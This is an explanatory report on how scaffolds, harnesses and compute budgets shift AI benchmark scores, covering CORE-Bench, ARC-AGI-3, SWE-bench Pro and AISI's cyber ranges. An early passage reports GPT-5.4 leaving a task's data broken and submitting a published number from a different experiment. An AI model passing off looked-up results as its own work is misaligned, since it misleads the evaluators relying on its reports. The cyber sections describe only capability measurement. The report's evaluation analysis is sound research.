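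Session records from one task show how a scaffold can have this effect. The agent had to rerun a program that sorts data into classes. In CORE-Agent, the links to the data pointed to the wrong folder. GPT-5.4 left the links broken, searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from a different experiment. Opus 4.6 met the same kind of fault, replaced the links and got the right answer. In Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 had its data, and it diagnosed and fixed a crash caused by an overlong file path. Part of CORE-Agent's low score with GPT-5.4 thus comes from a faulty set-up that a more persistent model could overcome.

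Agents that fixed the original code succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for agents that gave up on it and wrote their own. Agents fixed the code directly in 82% of Codex CLI runs and 49% of CORE-Agent runs. The models also read answers off a picture of a graph far more often in CORE-Agent. For GPT-5.4, the rate was 56% in CORE-Agent and 1% in Codex CLI. Reading the graph worked well after a clean run, but only about half the time when the agent had abandoned the code.

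Opus 4.5 got the same score in CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the two runs had different outcomes on 12 of the 39 tasks. For each task, Opus 4.5 succeeded in at least one of its scaffolds, and so did GPT-5.4. Nadgir and colleagues take this as a sign that scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve. That is plausible, but choosing the best result for each task also gives the model several attempts, and some outcomes would probably differ between runs even in the same scaffold. Separating the scaffold's effect from this variation would require repeated runs in each scaffold.

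To check whether high scores carry over to unfamiliar subjects, the researchers also wrote 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics. Twelve versions of the Codex CLI agent, with different models and settings, scored between 84% and 100%. The researchers removed five tasks after reviewing these same agents' failures, which may have raised the scores slightly. Since every agent used Codex CLI, we can't tell from these results whether other scaffolds would do as well in new fields.

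### How large the effect usually is

CORE-Bench is probably an extreme case. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The task explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. A pass-or-fail outcome has a variance of at most 1/4, so a factor that explains a share $v$ of it corresponds to a standard deviation in success rates of at most $\sqrt{v}/2$. Scaffolds therefore typically moved the score by less than 3 points, and models by up to about 8.

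The scaffolds had a much larger effect on the number of tokens (units of text) the models used. Kimi K3, for example, used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent as in another scaffold, Pi. *BankerToolBench* (2026) similarly found that the scaffold had a modest effect on the quality of investment-banking work and a substantial effect on running time.

Other comparisons have found much larger differences in scores. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published SWE-bench results for GPT-4o that range from 23.2% in SWE-agent to 38.8% in Agentless. Agentless is the simpler scaffold, and the survey concludes that extra features don't reliably help.

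Small tests can also exaggerate the effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one model's score on 15 customer-service tasks changed by up to 27 points when only the scaffold changed. But a different model's score changed by 13 points between runs with the same setup.

Someone choosing a model needs to know whether changing the scaffold changes the ranking. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how far different scaffolds agree in their rankings of the same models, with 1 for perfect agreement. The estimate is 0.15 on a test of web browsing and 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, though the first could plausibly be anywhere from almost 0 to 0.58. Opus 4.1 fell from first to last despite the high agreement on CORE-Bench, possibly because four Claude models of similar strength can easily change places. A leaderboard with both weak and strong models may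 keep roughly the same order in any scaffold.

These findings are consistent with each other if competent general-purpose scaffolds are fairly interchangeable and large gaps arise when a scaffold works poorly with a particular model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* and *BankerToolBench* mostly compared third-party scaffolds. The large gaps on CORE-Bench were between a research team's scaffold and one from the model's maker.

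### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. It rewards efficiency, so an agent can finish a level and still score badly. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for a completed level is

$$\min\left[1,\ \left(\frac{\text{actions a human needed}}{\text{actions the AI needed}}\right)^2\right]$$

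An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. An agent that forgets what it has learned about a game wastes actions, so the score depends partly on how the scaffold handles memory.

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, originally allowed no custom scaffolds on its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not engineers' ingenuity. For example, with a hand-made scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the scaffold's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

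In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* objected that the official set-up was unfair for a different reason: it discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the set-up also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises a long record. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI says it trains its models with both settings and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex.

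François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out scaffolds that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer. He conceded that using different settings for each company could make comparisons less equal, but found this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

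When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for it on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. The second run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The two runs used different reasoning settings, but that explains little of the gap, because Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning was set to "none", according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

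OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses the 99.9% and says the model has reached the top of the benchmark. ARC Prize considers both numbers valid because the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter tests what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize also thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under Standard conditions, and does not claim that Astra is one.

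The adapter contains no knowledge of the games, which had been ARC Prize's first worry, and its gains held up on games that ARC Prize keeps private. The 99.9% is therefore good evidence of what a customer could get with the same settings, but poor evidence of how much Astra improved on earlier models. It was widely compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, including in TNW's launch coverage, but TNW's later article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

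Later models show the same split. The adapter scores for the newer models below agree with ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that gives one number per model. The Standard scores come from a news report by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and are less certain:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
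| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Whether ARC-AGI-3 can still rank the best models depends on the scaffold. With the adapter, the four models score near the top and within 2.5 points of one another, so the test is close to saturation. On the same games with the Standard harness, the models differ by up to 31 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's scaffold, compared with its official score of 30.16%. The company was testing its own product, so the claim needs an independent check on the same games as the official score.

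### A common scaffold or the best available one

Testers who want to compare models usually run them all in the same scaffold, so that a difference in scores can't be due to better tools. For SWE-bench Pro, CAIS runs every model in Terminus-2, which provides only a command line. Mini-SWE-agent is a similarly bare scaffold.

Developers often use their own scaffolds, and the two approaches can disagree about which model is ahead:

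| Model | Terminus-2, run by CAIS | Codex CLI, run by CAIS | Developer's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6 points in the common scaffold but trails it by 4 in the developers' figures. Scaffolds explain only part of this reversal. CAIS's score for GPT-5.4 was 7 points below OpenAI's, and running the model in OpenAI's Codex CLI closed about 4 points of that gap. The remaining 3 or so are due to other differences, such as time limits or CAIS's blocks on GitHub.

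The scaffold matters even more to someone deciding whether a small, cheap model will do. In Terminus-2, GPT-5.4-nano is 13 points behind the full GPT-5.4. In Codex CLI, it is less than 3 points behind. A company that uses Codex could save money with the small model, but would have decided against it based on scores from the common scaffold, Terminus-2.

Which score to use depends on what the decision-maker can change. A company that subscribes to a finished agent such as Claude Code should look at that product's score, because it will never run the model in Terminus-2. A company that builds its own software and wants to be able to swap models will find scores from a common scaffold more useful, and a trial in its own software more useful still. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends measuring the model itself by testing it in several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions change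 between them. If the decision is about the deployed combination of model and scaffold, the test should measure the two together.

Tracking progress is harder because a fixed scaffold, which prevents better software from looking like a better model, can go out of date. The CORE-Bench team suspects that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. A more informative comparison runs the old and new models in both the old and new scaffolds, as in the CORE-Bench table of four Claude models. This requires at least twice as many runs.

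### Models trained with their maker's scaffold

Testing models on a common scaffold is fair only if none of them was specially prepared for that scaffold or for a very different one. That was easier to assume when people outside the model developers built most scaffolds. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team had expected models and scaffolds to be loosely connected, so that one standard scaffold could serve many models, but it came to doubt this after the Opus 4.5 result. One explanation it offers is that Anthropic had tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code.

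If a developer trains a model with a particular scaffold, the model adapts to that scaffold's tools and its way of handling memory. A test in a different scaffold then partly measures how well the model works with unfamiliar software. That is useful to a company planning to put the model into its own product, but the score will understate how well the model performs for a customer who uses the developer's product.

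In the results so far, models don't always do better in their maker's scaffold. OpenAI's models consistently did better in Codex CLI than in CAIS's command line, by 25 points for GPT-5. But Opus 4.6 did slightly better in CAIS's bare scaffold than in Anthropic's published result, and it solved three more CORE-Bench tasks in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code. Differences in settings could explain either Opus result.

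The CORE-Bench team expects this kind of training to favour model developers over independent scaffold makers, who can't adjust the model and may have to rewrite their software whenever a new model comes out. A buyer who sees a large advantage for the model developer's own scaffold should weigh it against the drawbacks of depending on that company.

### Safety thresholds and attackers

For a safety threshold, the best available scaffold is the relevant one, because an attacker can choose it too. The quantity of interest is closer to

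$$\max_{h\in A}\ s_{mh}$$

where $A$ is the set of scaffolds that an attacker could get or build. A test in a single standard scaffold gives only a lower limit on this. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model scoring 70% on a test like CORE-Bench Hard, Opus 4.5 would have fallen far short with CORE-Agent and passed with Claude Code. Averaging over scaffolds would not solve the problem, since an attacker needs only one that works.

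The best scaffold is also hard to identify. More complex scaffolds aren't reliably better, and one that suits the previous model may not suit the next, so evaluators have to try several. An attacker may also lack tools that the developer has. If the developer tests a model with private scaffolds, the score could overstate what outsiders would achieve. A company can limit which tools outsiders connect to a model they reach only through its servers, but it has much less control once the weights are public.

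*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed techniques such as tool use, prompting and scaffolding, and expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. Most of the gains were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold one. These estimates apply to much older models and to particular benchmarks, so they can't be carried over to current systems, but they show that a model's abilities can grow after its release without retraining. A developer that relies on a low score for a safety decision therefore needs to repeat the test when better scaffolds appear, even if the model hasn't changed.

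## Reasoning models and the compute allowed during a test

A score can rise without any change to the model or the scaffold if testers allow more test-time compute, which is the computation a system may use on a task during a test. The system can use it for longer reasoning, more steps or more attempts. Testers usually measure it in tokens.

The compute allowed during a test mattered little for older language models, which could answer a multiple-choice question by writing a single letter. Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which they train to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Such a model can try an approach, find a contradiction and start again, so it may solve a problem with 50,000 tokens that it fails with 2,000. Its performance on a test therefore varies with compute, and a published score shows its performance at only one compute level.

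Earlier testing protocols often allowed models very little compute. A prompt that asks only for the answer can keep a model from writing out the steps it needs, at least if the testers have also turned off its separate reasoning. A token cap can end a run mid-calculation, and the grader then marks the missing answer wrong. If the rules permit only one attempt, the model can't correct a mistake it would have found by trying out its answer. A low score under these rules may be accurate for a product with the same limits, but it understates what the model can do without them.

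### The o3 preview and its successors

In December 2024, OpenAI tested an unreleased preview of its o3 model on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of ARC Prize's visual puzzles, at two levels of compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the preview scored 75.7% on 100 private puzzles with 6 samples (separate attempts) per puzzle, at about $26 a puzzle. It scored 87.5% with 1,024 samples per puzzle, at about $4,560 a puzzle. ARC Prize has since revised its price estimates, but the larger run used roughly 172 times as much compute as the smaller one.

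The smaller run used 33.5 million tokens and the larger one 5.7 billion. Both used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the preview used the extra compute to make more attempts rather than longer ones. ARC Prize could only speculate about how the system arrived at its final answers. The larger run solved about 12 more puzzles, at a cost of about $38,000 each, whereas a person would solve one for about $5. ARC Prize responded by requiring a cost figure with every reported score.

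Customers never got a model that matched either result. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). Compute was not the only difference, because the released o3 was a different model and OpenAI had trained the preview on most of the benchmark's public training puzzles. But OpenAI confirmed that the product did not offer the preview's level of compute.

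At the high setting, the released o3 answered 37 of the 100 puzzles, got about 30 right, and timed out or failed to respond on the rest. Counting the missing answers as wrong gives 30%, which would make the high setting look much worse than medium. Ignoring them gives 82%, which is too high because o3 tended to finish the easier puzzles first. The score with unlimited time could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%, and ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.

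By November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 and several other models at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost, with a line joining each model's results at different reasoning settings. The lines typically level off as reasoning increases. The name of a setting is a poor substitute for the amount spent, because a higher setting can cost less. ARC Prize reports that on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at its highest setting and 35.2% with reasoning set to "none", and that the run at the highest setting cost about half as much.

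### Where a larger budget helps

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) measured these curves on seven benchmarks. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. For five of the benchmarks, they gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic between 5 and 30 million tokens per run. The scaffold summarised the record when it grew too long, and the models could submit answers repeatedly. After each submission, the scaffold reported whether the answer was right in half of the runs, and only that the answer had been saved in the other half.

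To draw a curve, the researchers recorded the number of tokens $\kappa_i$ at which run $i$ first reached its best score $s_i$. With $N$ runs, performance at a budget of $t$ tokens is

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\,\mathbf{1}[\kappa_i\le t]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\kappa_i\le t]$ is 1 if the run had reached its best score by then and 0 otherwise. A single set of long runs thus gives a result for every smaller budget, provided the model would have worked in the same way under a smaller cap.

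The table shows average gains in percentage points from three changes: a larger budget, more than one submission within a run, and ten short runs instead of one long run with the same total number of tokens. With ten short runs, a task counts as solved if any of them solved it.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Larger budget | More submissions | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
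| HLE (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

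Raising the token budget above the usual level increased scores on HLE and FrontierMath by about 12 points. The gain varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Most of the newer models were still improving on FrontierMath at 10 million tokens, while the two oldest had levelled off earlier. A test at the usual budget would therefore have understated the progress between generations.

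On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and raising the budget more than 600-fold added only 0.3 points. McFadyen and colleagues caution that the scaffold or the AI grader may have hidden some improvement. Still, this evidence gives someone buying a medical assistant little reason to pay for very long runs.

The gain on SWE-bench Pro is small for a different reason. Testers already run it with large budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. A test capped at 1 million tokens would have missed that improvement, but one capped at 16 million missed very little. AISI suggests that compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

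### Succeeding at least once

If a system succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The probability of at least one success is therefore

$$P_k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Even a 5% success rate gives a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts, because $0.95^{50}$ is about 0.08. At a 30% success rate, the chance is 83% after five attempts.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. It applies to a single task, and using a benchmark average in it can give a badly wrong result. A system that scores 5% on 100 tasks might have a 5% chance on every task, in which case 50 attempts at each should solve about 92 of them. Or it might always solve the same five tasks and never the others, in which case 50 attempts at each would still solve five.

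Real benchmarks are somewhere in between. On SWE-bench Pro, ten runs of 3 million tokens each solved 70.1% of the tasks at least once, compared with 67.3% for a single run of 30 million. If every task had the same chance of success, each short run would have solved only 11% of the tasks. That is implausibly low for these models, so their failures must be concentrated on particular tasks.

Someone also has to recognise the success. An attacker usually can, because the attempt either gained access to the system or didn't. The attacker can discard the failures and may need only one success, so a safety threshold should take account of $P_k$, where $k$ is the number of attempts an attacker could make. Outside a test, though, a failed attempt can alert the defenders, in which case later attempts are no longer independent and will probably have a lower chance of success.

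A user who needs the first answer to be right gets no benefit from a high $P_k$. The system that succeeds at least once in five attempts 83% of the time still fails on the first attempt 70% of the time. If the user asks five times and picks an answer at random because they can't tell which is correct, the chance that it is correct is still 30%.

On HLE, the models' first submission was right about 24% of the time, but at least one submission was right about 42% of the time. Further submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each one was correct and 9.3 points when it didn't. Even the smaller gain is larger than most users would get, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was right.

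The danger of this scoring rule is clearest on HealthBench. Ten short runs raised the share of cases with an above-median answer from 50% to 78%, but a doctor would get that improvement only by knowing which of the ten answers was best. When McFadyen and colleagues instead counted the first or last submission in each run without feedback, scores fell more on HealthBench than on any other benchmark, because models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A small pilot suggests that another language model could choose a good answer on some benchmarks, which would give users part of the benefit.

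### AISI's cyber evaluations

AISI's tests of cyber ability are the clearest case of a compute budget changing a safety result. Some are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must find a weakness in a self-contained target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, in which each run could use up to 50 million tokens.

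Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Older models gained less and levelled off sooner, while models released from November 2025 on could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. The long runs cost only about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60.

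The other tests are simulated networks, called cyber ranges. The range called The Last Ones has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The score is the number of steps completed. A run could use up to 100 million tokens.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reported 6 completions in 10 attempts for a later version of Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

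Ten attempts are too few to show that the later version is better. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least as large as 3 completions against 6 would occur by chance more than a third of the time. There is stronger evidence of improvement from AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before and the later version completed in 3 of 10 attempts.

The formula for repeated attempts is more reliable for the range than for a benchmark average, because each run is a fresh start on the same task. The observed success rate of 30% would again mean an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts. But 3 successes in 10 runs are compatible with any rate from about 7% to 65%, so the true chance could be as low as 29% or higher than 99%.

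The ranges are also easy targets, because they have no active defenders and models are not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The token budget also affects estimates of progress. AISI calculates time horizons like METR's, but for an 80% success rate, and it limits each run to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over the years. With 50 million tokens, the leading models' time horizon rises from roughly 2 hours to 14, and the trend over the past year becomes about 60% steeper. For example, a time horizon that doubled every four months with the smaller budget would double every two and a half months with the larger one.

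The 14-hour figure is rough and probably involves extrapolation, since AISI's longest capture-the-flag task in May 2026 had an estimated length of 12 hours. The later version of Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with the small token budget. AISI acknowledges that without this cap, success rates would be too high to calculate a time horizon. The cap holds scores down enough to keep the test usable for comparing models over time, but the resulting scores are a poor guide to what an attacker with more tokens could do.

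### What a small budget can rule out

No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million would therefore have recorded no completions for Mythos Preview, however many times AISI repeated it. When a task needs more steps than the budget allows, $p=0$ and the formula gives zero for every $k$.

The result at 10 million tokens would still have been correct for an attacker who could not use more than that in a run. But AISI's average run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10, so almost any attacker could have afforded to go past 10 million. The developer therefore could not have concluded from that result that the model was unable to complete the attack.

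Results from larger budgets may also rule out less than they seem to. AISI ran Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex 15 times each with up to 10 million tokens, but only five times with up to 100 million. None completed the range. If $n$ attempts all fail, the highest success rate compatible with that result at the 95% level is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

After five failures in five attempts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 45%. After ten failures, the number Opus 4.6 had, it is 26%, which would still give an attacker a 78% chance of at least one success in five tries. Opus 4.6 got only halfway through the steps on average, which makes such a high rate unlikely. Without the step counts, a result of "0 out of 10" would be much weaker evidence that the rate is low.

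AISI notes that until late 2025, a larger token budget rarely changed the result, because models lost track of what they had done or could not recover from errors. Sonnet 4.5 levelled off well short of completing The Last Ones, even with far more tokens. For a model like that, a low score at a modest budget was reasonable evidence of low ability. The same budget became misleading when evaluators applied it to models that could make use of more tokens.

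### Whether a test can ever be current

One might object that if more compute always raises a score, every result is out of date as soon as someone runs the test for longer. Reporting the compute budget would then reveal the problem but not fix it.

Allowing more compute during a test doesn't always raise scores much. HealthBench scores barely moved, and ARC Prize found that on easy puzzles o3's high setting often reached the same answers as medium while using more tokens. The later version of Mythos Preview levelled off on The Last Ones before it reached 100 million tokens. Once scores have levelled off, using more tokens in the same setup won't change the result much, although a better scaffold might.

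If the curve is still rising, the evaluator can report the whole curve and state which budget the decision is based on. A company that will pay at most $2 a job should use the score at $2. A developer worried about a well-funded criminal group should use the score at whatever that group could spend, including on repeated attempts.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the success rate rises evenly with each doubling, the slope is

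$$\frac{30-5}{\log_2(50/2)}\approx5.4\ \text{points per doubling}$$

Reaching 50% would then take about 13 times as many tokens again, or roughly 650 million. A buyer would probably stop long before that, but a well-funded attacker might not. The straight line could bend, so the estimate can't replace a test with that many tokens.

The objection is right about falling prices. If the price of a token halves, an attacker with the same money can buy twice as many, which in this example adds 5.4 points without any new model. A developer that has measured the curve can look up the new score, while one that has only a single score must run the test again. If the curve was still rising at the highest budget tested, the developer knows only a lower limit on the score at larger budgets.

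Irregular's measure, cost per success, helps evaluators choose a token budget for attackers who can retry. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It tends to be high when the budget is too small for anything to succeed, fall as successes appear, and rise again when extra tokens only prolong runs that will fail anyway. An attacker who wants to save money would use a budget near the one with the lowest cost per success, so a test that stops at a smaller budget overstates the attack's cost.

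Measuring the curve isn't especially expensive. McFadyen and colleagues used a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and at $10 a run, five runs of each task would cost about $3,550 per model. Longer tasks will cost more. AISI is trying to predict results at high budgets from cheaper runs, and to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more compute no longer lets a model solve harder tasks.

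## Which decisions survive, and what each repair fixes

Many researchers know that leaked answers, outdated tasks and weak set-ups distort scores, and still rely on benchmarks. They argue that a distorted test can put models in the right order even when every score on it is wrong. The argument has two premises:

1. The distortion affects all the models alike.
2. The decision depends only on the models' order.

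If both are true, the wrong scores do little harm. Most evidence for this view comes from before language models, when developers trained competing models on the same data.

### The case for rankings

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends rankings in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay announcing his book on the subject. He points out that popular models ranked in much the same order on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in only ten classes. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data made as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the order was again the same. Accuracies did not carry over between datasets, so Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

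Every design in those comparisons was trained on the same data, so none had an advantage from its training data. *On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models* (Salaudeen, Dorner and Hase, 2025) distinguishes comparing methods under controlled conditions from judging one finished model. A distortion that is the same for every model doesn't change how the methods rank. Judging a finished model requires a valid absolute score, and contamination or an unsuitable task can bias that score.

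Hardt doubts that the earlier stability of model rankings extends to language models, because a worse model may score higher if it was better prepared for the test. Many benchmarks also combine several tasks into one ranking, and adding weak models to such a benchmark can change the order of the strongest models. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

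There is some recent evidence in favour of rankings. Paul, in *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, a 2026 workshop paper, predicts that rankings will survive changes that keep a question's structure, while scores will collapse on tests with a new structure. The paper measures agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, the share in the same order is

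$$\frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

Across 264,761 paraphrased questions, Kendall's τ for model rankings stayed above 0.9, so at least 95% of model pairs kept their order. Scores fell on successor tests, from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, and from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro.

Paraphrasing is a weak test for memorization, though. In the SchrodingerRepo experiment, rewording the SWE-bench issues barely changed the models' scores, although disguising the code lowered them. A ranking could therefore stay the same after paraphrasing and still reflect which models remember the most.

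Scores fell on successor tests for several reasons. ARC-AGI-3's games are a different kind of test from the earlier puzzles, and newer models have far surpassed the launch score of 0.37%. OpenAI's audits suggest that flawed items put SWE-bench Pro's effective ceiling 7 or 8 points below SWE-bench Verified's, which could explain part of the 16-point fall. Still, the falls show that nobody should assume a score on one test will carry over to its successor.

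Paul also found two models that scored 100% on a test but differed about 40-fold in their sensitivity to paraphrase. The ranking showed them tied, though a buyer who needs a system to cope with users' varied wording would want to know about the difference.

### Distortions that affect some models more than others

The formula for a contaminated score, with $h$ for the share of items solved honestly and $r$ for the share of the rest passed from memory, can be rearranged to show when an order survives:

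$$s=r+(1-r)\,h$$

When $r$ is the same for every model, a higher $h$ always gives a higher $s$, so the order is correct. The only harm is that the gaps between models are multiplied by $1-r$, which makes close models harder to separate on a small test.

The models' order can change when $r$ differs between them. Suppose model A would solve 60% of the items without memorized answers and model B would solve 55%. If A has memorized the answers to 5% of the items it would otherwise fail, and B has memorized the answers to 20% of the items it would otherwise fail, A scores 62% and B scores 64%.

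Memorisation is less likely to erase a large lead than a small one. Rough estimates from BenchChecker's results put $r$ at about 9% for Doubao-Seed and 19% for GPT-5 on the flagged SWE-bench tasks. At those rates, the model that memorised less could lose a real lead of about 2.5 points if it solves 80% of the items, or 6 points if it solves 50%. Leading models often differ by less than that.

Models also differ in how much training they have had on the kind of task a benchmark tests. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ran 61 open models on 24 benchmarks, first as they were and then after training every model on the same data for each benchmark. Before this training, the average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52, which means they agreed on the order of about 76% of model pairs. Afterwards it was 0.76, or 88% of pairs, and agreement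 rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, MathQA and GSM8K, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so many pairs should have been easy to order, and 76% agreement is low for such a varied group. Large commercial models may behave differently. The result is still a problem for anyone relying on an untreated ranking, because it suggests that much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from unequal preparation.

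*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Wang and Heckel compared a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions that other researchers had trained further to improve its reasoning. In published scores, these versions led the base model by 27 points on average. Wang and Heckel then briefly trained every model on the test format, using one question with its answer and the remaining questions without theirs. Where no answer was supplied, the training rewarded whichever answer the model gave most often. The lead almost disappeared, although models distilled from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage.

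Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task more than better reasoning. Their short training course may also have taught the base model some mathematics, since it resembles the training the other versions had received. Either way, a model's rank without the course mostly reflected whether it had already had similar training.

Developers can also train for a particular leaderboard. On sites called arenas, people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that training on data from arena votes raised a model's arena score but had little or no effect on its MMLU score, which ranged from 64.4% to 66.5% across the three versions tested. San Joaquin and colleagues cite Llama 4 as an example, which Meta had tuned specifically for conversational benchmarks.

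Agent evaluations rank complete systems more reliably than they rank the underlying models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the observed differences would persist under new tasks and conditions. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems, each a model with a fixed scaffold, and between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models. A company buying a finished agent can therefore trust the ranking much more than a company that plans to put a model into its own software.

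### Decisions that need more than an order

A correct ranking is enough for a buyer who has already decided to buy one of the candidates and would pay the same for any of them. If the better model costs three times as much, the buyer needs to know how much better it is. If the buyer might keep doing the work by hand, even that is not enough, because the best model on the list may still be too weak.

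Applying a safeguard threshold always requires accurate absolute scores, not just a correct ranking. Suppose a developer has promised safeguards for any model that scores 60%, and contamination adds 10 points to every model's score. The models are still ranked correctly, but a model that would score 52% without contamination now scores 62% and triggers the safeguards.

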